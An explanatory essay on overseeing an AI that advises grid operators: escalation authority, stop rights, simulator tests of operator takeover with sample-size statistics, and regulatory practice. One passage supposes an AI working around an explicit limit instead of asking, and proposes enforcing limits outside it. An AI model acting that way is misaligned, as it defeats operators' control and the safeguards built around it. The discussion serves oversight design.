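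Some organisations avoid the delay of escalation by giving the operator permission in advance. Power grids are a good example, because cutting off customers is drastic and a late decision can cause a much larger blackout.

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had failed shortly after 14:00 without its operators noticing. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The loss of another line at 16:06 set off an uncontrollable cascade. Nobody had tried to cut off demand around Cleveland and Akron, though a joint US-Canadian task force later concluded that cutting at least 1,500 megawatts there early enough might have averted the blackout.

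The task force recommended protection from lawsuits and retaliation for operators who disconnect customers under approved guidelines. It also wanted regulators to say publicly that such disconnections are not a sign of failure. Both measures address a weakness of formal authority, since an operator who expects to lose her job over a blackout will phone her manager even if the rules don't require it.

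Industry policy had called for operators to have such authority before 2003, but compliance was voluntary. Under a North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard in effect from 2005, grid companies were expected to have written procedures allowing operators to disconnect customers without approval from higher-level staff. Congress also passed a law in 2005 that made NERC's standards enforceable, as the task force had urged. NERC has since replaced the 2005 standard with a more general requirement that grid companies act to keep their areas reliable.

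The 2003 blackout is weaker evidence for this authority than it may appear, because FirstEnergy's operators did not understand that they had an emergency, even though people at other organisations had called them about problems on the lines. They were not waiting for permission, and having it in advance would have helped them only after they understood the situation. Advance permission therefore has to come with working alarms.

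There is also a case for making the operator ask, because a second person who has not yet formed a view may catch a mistake, as could have happened at Three Mile Island, and a wrong blackout can kill. A company should insist on that check when there are hours to decide, but with 90 seconds it would do better to let the operator act and inform her supervisor at the same time, so that the supervisor can reconsider while the district can still be reconnected. An AI does not automatically inherit the operator's authority, so if the company wants it to disconnect districts when she has not answered, somebody has to authorise that separately.

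### Authority to stop

It often makes sense to give many people the right to stop something dangerous, though not the right to start it. The US offshore oil and gas industry works this way under a rule that regulators adopted in 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Everyone on a platform has the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" may decide that the danger has passed and work can resume.

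Letting anyone stop an operation but restricting who can restart it suits urgent situations. The person who first notices a gas leak may be a cook or a contractor, and an unnecessary stop usually does far less harm than an explosion. Restarting is less urgent, so it can wait for someone who knows the whole operation.

General US law on refusing dangerous work is narrower and explicitly depends on time. Federal rules protect an employee who refuses a task because of a real danger of death or serious injury only if there is too little time to have the danger removed through the normal enforcement channels. Where possible, the employee must also have escalated the problem by asking the employer to correct it.

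A right to stop the system has to specify which actions it covers. Halting all switching protects a technician who is touching a line, but it also lets an overloaded line elsewhere keep heating. The grid company could let anyone halt switching on a particular line and leave the rest of the grid to the operator.

The EU AI Act puts a comparable duty on organisations. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the Act's incident-reporting rules for providers apply to the deployer instead. This fallback is useful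 in an escalation rule because the incident must still be reported when the provider does not respond.

The grid company, as deployer, does not need the supplier's permission to suspend the system. This matters because the supplier may have commercial reasons to keep it running. But Article 26(5) places the duty to suspend on the company rather than on the operator on shift, so the company has to decide who may suspend the AI overnight. The article also does not specify what takes over the AI's work. The duty is better suited to a fault that emerges over days than to one that appears during a storm. It takes effect with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, in December 2027 at the earliest.

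### Divided authority in air traffic control

Air traffic control shows how an organisation can divide decisions so that most need no escalation. Gaube and colleagues give an example in which an AI predicts conflicts between aircraft and recommends solutions. Controllers make the immediate decisions for their own sectors of airspace. Planning controllers coordinate traffic flow and the handover of aircraft between sectors. Supervisors decide whether to switch the AI on or off.

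Authority is divided according to how much each decision affects. A controller can reject one recommendation in seconds, and doing so affects a few aircraft in a single sector. Switching off the system affects every controller in the room, some of whom may be relying on it at that moment, so a person with a view of all the sectors should decide.

A controller who doubts a recommendation can accept, change or override it, or seek verification from pilots, supervisors or ground staff. For more serious problems, the controller can contact on-call technical support. Gaube and colleagues also list temporarily disabling particular AI functions as a possible real-time decision. That option overlaps with the supervisor's authority over the system, so a control centre that adopted the scheme would have to decide whether a controller may disable a function first and tell the supervisor afterwards.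 It would be hard to defend making a controller wait while a faulty function keeps producing bad advice for the sector.

Such a division works only if the people in it can reach one another. On the night of the Überlingen collision, controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging and repeatedly tried to phone their colleague in Zurich. They could not get through because technicians had taken the main telephone system down for maintenance and the backup was faulty. The Zurich controller also had no supervisor available.

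Adding overseers does not always improve oversight. In their analysis of an AI used in hiring, Gaube and colleagues found that two people with formal responsibility might each leave a problem to the other. When control room operators have only seconds to act, the rules should name one person for each decision.

### AI that asks too often or too seldom

An AI that asks about everything is safe only as long as people have time to answer. In the queue with 30 requests an hour, one more request adds about 22 minutes of waiting in total, 4.5 for itself and a combined 18 for the requests behind it. A needless question can therefore delay an urgent one from another machine. People who are asked often also learn to approve without reading. Herrmann proposes replacing or reconfiguring an AI that needs constant correction, and the same remedy suits one that constantly asks.

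An AI that asks too rarely is harder to detect than one that asks too often. A company can count the questions whose answers changed nothing, but the log doesn't show the questions the AI failed to ask. To find those, an experienced operator has to review a sample of the actions the AI took alone and judge whether it should have asked. If the operator finds no missed questions in 300 actions, the true rate is probably below 1%. The company needs to measure both needless and missed questions, because an AI can easily reduce either kind by increasing the other.

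An AI might also work around an explicit limit instead of stopping to ask. That would be a serious fault in an AI that people rely on to escalate, because its designers may expect it to stop at exactly such limits.

Making such an AI less confident might not be enough, because it may ask whenever it is unsure which action is best but still treat a restriction as an obstacle to the task. The grid company should therefore enforce its most important limits outside the AI. The switching equipment could reject any command to disconnect a district unless the operator has approved it or a valid advance authorisation covers it, and send her the rejected command as a proposal. If she does not answer by the deadline, the system could cut off the factories that have agreed to be disconnected.

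## Testing takeover ability in simulation

The grid company now has rules on who may override the AI, what the system does when nobody answers and whom the operator may call. It does not yet know whether its operators can do what those rules require, and it has to find out in a simulator.

The test should show that ordinary operators, with their normal workload and without warning, notice the problem, choose a suitable remedy and stabilise the grid within the time available. Many tests show less than this. The participants may be the company's best engineers, or they may have nothing to do except wait for the alarm. Some tests stop timing when someone presses a button, whether or not the line then cools.

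The company cannot rely on its designers' expectations instead of testing in simulation. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, NASA, 2025) points out that crews do not always react to a failure as designers anticipate. After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two standards committees to take this into account. The industry still has no well-established guide to validating the assumptions about crews in an aircraft's safety assessment.

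### A test for the control room

Over a few months, each participant works several four-hour shifts in a copy of the control room. The shifts include telephone calls, routine switching and minor alarms, and most pass without an emergency. In the others, a storm overloads a line, and the operator must give a suitable command by second 80, ten seconds before the line disconnects.

| Scenario | What happens | What counts as a pass |
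|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong and confident | It proposes the district with the hospital and shows 97% confidence. The operator heard earlier that the hospital's generator is under repair | She relieves the line in time and the hospital keeps its power |
| The AI is right and the operator doubts it | It proposes a district across the city. A colleague has mentioned that it made a mistake last week | She accepts in time, or finds a remedy that works as well |
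| The AI fails silently | Its data freeze, and it goes on showing normal loads | She notices from other instruments and relieves the line herself |
| The operator is absent | Nobody answers | The system cuts off the factories that agreed to it and alerts a second desk |

Takeover tests need separate pass marks for scenarios where the AI is right and scenarios where it is wrong. If a test averaged equal numbers of both, an operator who accepted every proposal would score 50%, and so would one who rejected every proposal. The physicians who judged heart sounds with a failing AI accepted some wrong proposals and rejected some correct ones, which is a good reason to test the same people in both situations.

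It is hard to make operators doubt a correct proposal on demand, so the company can try out several correct proposals on a few operators who will not take part in the test, and use the ones that about half of these operators find odd.

Testing a silent failure sometimes reveals a design fault. If the frozen screen looks normal and no other instrument shows the overload until second 70, the operator has only ten seconds to respond, and training won't help her much. The company should then add an independent alarm and repeat the test.

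The company can run the scenario with an absent operator thousands of times overnight, with different storms and faults, because an absent operator is the only kind a computer can simulate perfectly. It needs human participants only for a variant in which the operator returns halfway through, finds the factories already cut off and has to understand what the system has done before she adds a command of her own.

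The storms should also vary, because results from a single storm apply only to that storm. The company should draw each trial at random from a large collection of scenarios, including faults for which it has no written procedure. Neogi and colleagues report that equipment malfunctions contributed to 55% of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe, and that in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction.

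### Participants, measures and pass marks

The company should choose participants at random from the duty roster, including people who mostly work nights. It should exclude anyone who helped design the AI or its displays. Participants know that some shifts may contain an emergency, but not which ones, and they agree not to discuss the scenarios with colleagues.

The main measure is whether the line stayed connected, its load stayed within limits for the next ten minutes, and the remedy harmed no one. The times at which the operator noticed the overload and gave her command help explain a failure. Response time alone can miss an improvement. *How simulators are solving the challenge of control handovers* (de Vries, 2021), an article that promotes a simulator maker's products, describes a Delft study of 30 drivers. Some resumed control while the automation still lightly guided the wheel, and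 others took over from automation that switched off at once. Drivers with the guidance swerved less but reacted no faster.

The company should write down its pass marks and give them to the regulator before the first trial. Otherwise it will be tempted to pass an operator whose 84-second response was slightly too late, or to discard a failure because the operator had a cold. The plan should also state which technical faults make a trial invalid.

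The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the emergency occurs. If a severe overload happens every two years, a 5% failure rate means one failure every 40 years on average, and a 1% rate means one every 200 years. The 5% limit may be enough if the factories' contracts would prevent most of the harm when an operator is late.

### How many trials

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 5%, this is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59. So if 59 operators all pass, the company can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, because a rate of 5% or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1%, 299 operators must all pass.

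| Failures allowed | Trials to show a rate below 5% | Trials to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

A test that allows no failures is short, but good operators often fail it. In the earlier example, an AI forecast gave operators 180 seconds. The remedy needs ten seconds to work, which leaves them 170, and 1.9% of them respond too late. That is well under the 5% limit, yet they have only a one in three chance of completing 59 trials without a late response. A test with 181 trials and four permitted failures is equally strict about the 5% limit, and they would pass it about three times in four.

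The company has to choose its test plan in advance. If it runs 59 trials, sees one failure and then adds 34 trials to reach 93, it has given itself a second chance to pass and can no longer claim 95% confidence.

These numbers apply to each scenario separately, but the company can test the same 59 operators in every scenario, provided that the order varies and one emergency does not reveal the next. For example, an operator can face the confident error in March and the silent failure in June.

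Exact response times provide more information than pass or fail results. If 20 operators have a median response time of 60 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, standard statistical tables support the claim, with 95% confidence, that 95% of operators respond within 199 seconds. If the sample matches the whole workforce exactly, the real figure is 137 seconds. The higher figure allows for the uncertainty of testing so few people. The calculation assumes that the slowest operators' times follow the same distribution as everyone else's. An operator who misreads the alarm may never respond, so a company should not rely on this method alone.

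Designers sometimes cite a much smaller number. *How To Specify the Participant Group Size for Usability Studies* discusses the popular advice that five participants will discover over 80% of an interface's problems, and warns that a particular study may not achieve this. The advice works for problems that many people have. If a confusing label misleads 31% of users, there is an 84% chance that it will mislead at least one of five participants. But five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so five people are enough to help improve a display before the test but too few for the test itself.

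### Repeated runs by the same crew

Sixty runs by six crews are weaker evidence than sixty runs by sixty crews. If one crew in ten always fails because it misunderstands a certain display, and the others never fail, the overall failure rate is 10%. If the company tests six crews ten times each, there is a 53% chance that none of them misunderstands the display and all 60 runs succeed. With 60 different crews tested once each, the chance that all 60 runs succeed is 0.2%.

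Usually the runs of one crew are similar but not identical. Statisticians describe the similarity with a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. If each crew does m runs, the effective number of independent trials is roughly

total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If twelve crews do five runs each and the correlation between runs by the same crew (ρ) is 0.5, the 60 runs give about as much information as 20 independent trials. If none of the runs fails, the test shows only that the failure rate is below 14%, with 95% confidence. Crews also learn from each run, so later runs may overstate how well they would cope the first time.

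A company with 40 operators cannot supply 59 independent participants. If all 40 pass, it can claim a failure rate below about 7%, which may be acceptable with a good default action. It could also pool its results with other grid companies that use the same AI and the same displays. Testing each operator twice and reporting 80 trials would be misleading.

### Validation of nuclear control rooms

Nuclear regulators have some of the most developed practice in this kind of testing. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing how designers have handled human factors, calls for "integrated system validation" of a new control room. Crews operate a realistic simulation of the whole plant with the intended displays, procedures and staffing, and evaluators check whether the crew and equipment together meet requirements the designers set beforehand.

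Much of the guide is meant to prevent flattering results. It excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen because they are especially good. Designers should not select only scenarios that are familiar, easy to stage or certain to end well. The scenarios should include failed instruments and displays, heavy workload and problems that require more than following a procedure. Evaluators measure the state of the plant as well as the crew's actions, awareness and workload. If a crew fails a measure that the designers chose as pass or fail, the designers must resolve the cause before the NRC will accept the design.

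A validation usually involves only a few crews. If six crews all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, so the number of passes cannot show that failures are rare. Evaluators rely more on whether different measures agree and how much time the crews had to spare. This is reasonable when automatic protection covers the first half hour, but it would be weak evidence for a control room where safety depends on one operator acting within 90 seconds.

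US nuclear plants can also use a simulator to show that crews could take over if a software fault makes an automatic system fail. Under NRC guidance, the plant estimates the time required on paper, checks the estimate in a preliminary test, confirms it during integrated system validation and then monitors it for as long as the plant relies on the manual action. Each crew's time, plus a margin, has to fit within the time available; it is not enough for the average to fit.

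In an international study at the Halden simulator in Norway, the choice of scenario strongly affected whether crews responded in time. Fourteen crews dealt with a leak between a reactor's cooling circuit and a steam generator. In a standard version, nearly all isolated the leak within the allotted time. In a harder version, a broken steam line and missing radiation readings made the leak harder to recognize, and about half took too long. A plant that tested only the standard version would have concluded that its crews could do the task.

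### Recurrent simulator training of pilots

Pilots return to the simulator throughout their careers. European rules generally require airline pilots to pass a proficiency check every six months. In simulators, pilots practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to rehearse in a real aircraft, such as an engine failure during take-off just after the aircraft has become too fast to stop on the runway. The best simulators are realistic enough for an experienced pilot to qualify on a new type of airliner without flying the real one first.

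The checks produce far more data than a nuclear validation. An airline with 3,000 pilots collects 6,000 results a year and can see which tasks pilots fail. But a check mostly tests whether each pilot meets a standard, and pilots largely know what is coming. For example, they expect an engine failure during take-off because it is a regular part of the programme.

In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots handled abnormal events well when these were presented in the form familiar from training, but responded more slowly and much less consistently when the same events came unexpectedly. The study is small, but its lesson for the grid company is fairly clear. An operator who has rehearsed one storm many times may have learned to handle only that scenario. Airlines have begun to adopt "evidence-based training", which uses more varied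 scenarios and assesses general skills such as problem-solving as well as set manoeuvres.

In the power industry, a NERC standard similarly requires many North American grid operators to receive emergency training with simulation technology. It does not require a company to prove that its operators' failure rate is below any particular figure.

### Simulation in the 2026 UN driving rules

UN Regulation 185, which is still a draft, and the parallel Global Technical Regulation will require carmakers to present evidence about simulation. Both rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety case. The draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Manufacturers combine simulation with track and public-road tests, and authorities may require demonstrations, audits or further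 tests.

A manufacturer may use simulation results as evidence only if it can show that its "toolchain" is credible. The toolchain is the set of programs that together model the vehicle, its sensors, the road and other traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 amendment to the global text requires manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. Authorities can also use simulation for confirmatory tests. Under an April proposal for the guidance, they should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability, but the scenarios may lie outside the conditions for which the automated system was designed.

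The idea is sound, since a model that engineers have checked only on dry roads is poor evidence of how a vehicle will behave on ice, but putting it into practice is harder. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, supports the global regulation but calls its rules on simulation extremely prescriptive. It objects to the rules on individual employees' qualifications and argues that assessors should focus on whether the simulation's outputs are reliable. It also complains that the text sets no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer cannot know when it has tested enough.

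The complaint about employees is only partly convincing, because an assessor who cannot repeat thousands of simulations has to judge the people and methods that produced them. The complaint about "sufficient" is stronger, because regulators in the vehicle rules forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) are still working out related questions for other regulations. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and auditors' skills among the points that still needed agreement at a workshop in May 2026.

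Even an excellent model of a car cannot show that its driver will respond. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, says that a vehicle's technical ability to drive does not ensure that everyday drivers will know how to operate the system safely in real conditions.

### Tests of the fallback user's response

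A guidance document explains how to apply the regulations but adds no new obligations. Two proposals for this document, both dated 30 April 2026, affect how many people a manufacturer has to test.

The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) rewrote the explanation of paragraph 7.3.2.14, on whether a manufacturer has sufficiently tested the fallback response. The new text refers to the scope of the tests and encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and justify their total number. It drops the earlier references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

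A second European Commission proposal with the same title and date explains paragraph 8.3.2.4.1.4, on representative participants. The people who test the system should reflect the behaviour, skills and characteristics of those likely to use it, and should not all be engineers. The proposal also encourages manufacturers to provide statistical calculations that explain the number of participants and the assumptions behind it.

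The Commission therefore kept some sample sizes in its guidance but removed them from the explanation manufacturers would consult when planning tests of the fallback response. That seems a mistake, because two hundred scenarios with five test drivers cover many situations but very few people. A fixed sample size for every system would be too rigid, since a driverless taxi has no fallback user and a slow shuttle may pose less risk. The guidance could instead ask each manufacturer to state a failure rate and show that its sample supports it.

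The latest version, a consolidated revision dated 18 September 2026, followed discussion of nearly 60 change requests. GlobalAutoRegs' public description of it lists interactions with users, test environments and safety cases, but does not mention user numbers or sample sizes. It is therefore unclear whether the revision restores those numbers, which would in any case be advisory. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working group sent the revision to the UN forum for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027.

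More changes may follow. GlobalAutoRegs lists a paper dated 30 September 2026 in which Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The European Commission's outlook for the next phase, dated 1 October, lists the suitability of safety-case tests and the generation of evidence among the matters to reconsider.

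### How well simulators predict real performance

A simulator has absolute validity if people perform in it as they do in reality, for example with the same response times. It has relative validity if conditions rank in the same order as in reality, for example if the display that produces faster responses in the simulator also does so in real use.

In 2017, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared takeovers by 26 drivers in a simulator with takeovers by 12 drivers using Tesla's Autopilot on a public motorway. Results from the two settings correlated strongly, but drivers generally resumed control faster on the road. This is good evidence of relative validity for non-emergency takeovers. The study provides less support for simulations of urgent takeovers, because the researchers could not ethically expose motorway drivers to a real emergency.

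A company choosing between two displays needs only relative validity, but a pass mark of 80 seconds requires absolute validity or a correction. The company can estimate a correction from minor overloads, which are common enough to compare times in the simulator with times on the real grid. If operators take 40 seconds to resolve them in the simulator and 50 seconds on the real grid, the company could tighten its simulator pass mark from 80 seconds to 64. The ratio might differ in a severe overload, but the corrected mark would still be better than the original.

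The simulator's physics can also be wrong. In 2019 Boeing had to correct the software of 737 MAX simulators, which reportedly understated how hard it was to turn the trim wheel by hand at high speed, a task the Ethiopian crew had been unable to do. Older airliner simulators did not have to reproduce a full stall accurately, so they were unsuitable for practising recovery from one. The US aviation regulator tightened the requirements in 2016, and airlines had to start training pilots in full stalls in 2019.

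A grid company can check its simulator by replaying a recorded disturbance and comparing the result with the measurements. The Iberian blackout would be a demanding test, because a simulator that models only the load on each line could not reproduce the blackout's oscillations or rising voltage. Operators who trained on such a simulator might learn to cut power to districts when that would do harm.

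### Operators who expect a failure

Expecting an event can halve the time people take to respond to it. In a 2000 review of research on drivers' braking, Green estimated that fully alert drivers who expect to brake take about 0.7 seconds. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to an ordinary but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds to respond to a real surprise.

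Surprise matters even more when the deadline is tight. If rehearsed operators take a median of 40 seconds to respond, with the same spread as before, 8% miss an 80-second deadline. If surprise raises the median to 60 seconds, 28% miss it. A company could record an acceptable result in rehearsals and still have more than one in four operators respond too late when surprised.

Long, uneventful simulated shifts make operators less suspicious, but anyone who enters a simulator still suspects that something will go wrong. Airport security avoids this by testing screeners during normal work. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real luggage, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. The grid company could similarly insert an occasional wrong proposal into the AI's routine advice. The system would have to block the resulting command and reveal the test at once,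 and tests should never run while the grid is under stress. Operators who know about the inserted errors may also distrust correct advice.

### Simulated operators

Computer models of operators are inexpensive, aren't subject to fatigue and can be run through a very large number of simulated storms. Neogi and colleagues describe how Amy Pritchett's group turned a plan for delivering cookies by drone into a computational model of the people and machines involved. The group used it to examine how monitoring depends on who has which information and when each of them checks. Designers can use such a model before there is equipment for real operators to try.

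A large number of runs does not make the model correct, however. If its author assumes that operators notice an alarm within 20 seconds, a million runs will estimate the consequences of that assumption precisely without testing whether it is true. A language model that plays the operator has the same weakness, but it is harder to see because the model may give plausible reasons for each command. All its runs also come from one model, so they are not independent samples of a workforce. Nor has it been through the hours of uneventful monitoring that can dull a real operator's attention.

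Predictions of real crews' performance are not very dependable either. In the Halden study, teams of analysts predicted how hard the crews would find each task before seeing the results. Their predictions differed considerably, sometimes even between teams using the same method. Simulated operators are therefore best used to find scenarios that look dangerous, which the company can then test with people, and the 59 trials have to involve human operators.

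### When to test again

A test result applies to the particular AI, display, procedure and workforce tested, so a change in any of them is a reason to test again.

Updates to the AI are the most frequent change. A full test with 59 operators working three half-day shifts each takes about 700 working hours, so repeating it every month is unrealistic. The company can first run the old and new versions on the same few thousand stored cases, without operators. If both versions make nearly the same proposals, with similar confidence and at similar times, a small check with operators is probably enough. If the new version makes different kinds of mistakes or expresses its confidence differently, the company should repeat the affected scenarios in full.

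Some proposals would rely more on the developer's own controls. A Dutch presentation from October 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes an "AI management system" for vehicles that would regulate AI through organisational processes, including change control and monitoring, so that authorities would not have to re-approve each model update. This would suit frequent small updates, as long as change control covers the effect on users as well as on the software.

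Skills also fade when nothing changes, mental skills often more than manual ones. The six-month cycle for pilots is a sensible starting point, but a company can do better by testing a few randomly chosen operators each month and shortening the interval if their results decline. Testing five operators a month would provide 60 new trials a year, although a small company would soon be retesting the same people.

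Real events should also prompt a new test. Suppose the simulator results imply that 2% of operators respond late, but three of the first ten real overloads end with a late response. If the 2% rate were correct, the chance of three or more late responses in ten would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the test was almost certainly too easy.

### Live drills without the AI

A simulator contains only what its builders thought to include. In a live drill, the company switches off the AI for a few hours and operators, including newer staff who may never have worked a shift without it, run the real grid with their other tools. They may discover that the alarm list is unreadable without the AI's sorting, that a supposedly independent display takes its data from the AI, or that only one engineer still knows how to plan switching by hand.

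A NERC standard already requires North American grid control centres to test their backup arrangements every year. The test must show how long the move to the backup takes and that the backup works for at least two continuous hours. A grid company could add a drill without the AI to the same programme and record how long operators take to regain stable manual control.

The drill needs safeguards because it affects real customers. It should take place on a quiet day, with the AI still calculating in the background, hidden from operators. A supervisor can watch the AI's output and end the drill if the grid approaches a stated limit. Later drills can last a whole day to test whether the company has enough skilled people for three shifts.

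Like a five-person usability study, the drill is useful mainly for finding problems, which the company can fix and then add to the simulator. It takes place on a quiet day, so it cannot prove that anyone would cope with a storm, and it involves too few people to establish a failure rate.

When the drill ends and the AI is switched back on, the company can let it give advice for the first hour while the operators keep control. The operators and the AI can then examine each disagreement without a deadline, and the company can learn from these disagreements whether its operators can still tell when the AI is wrong.
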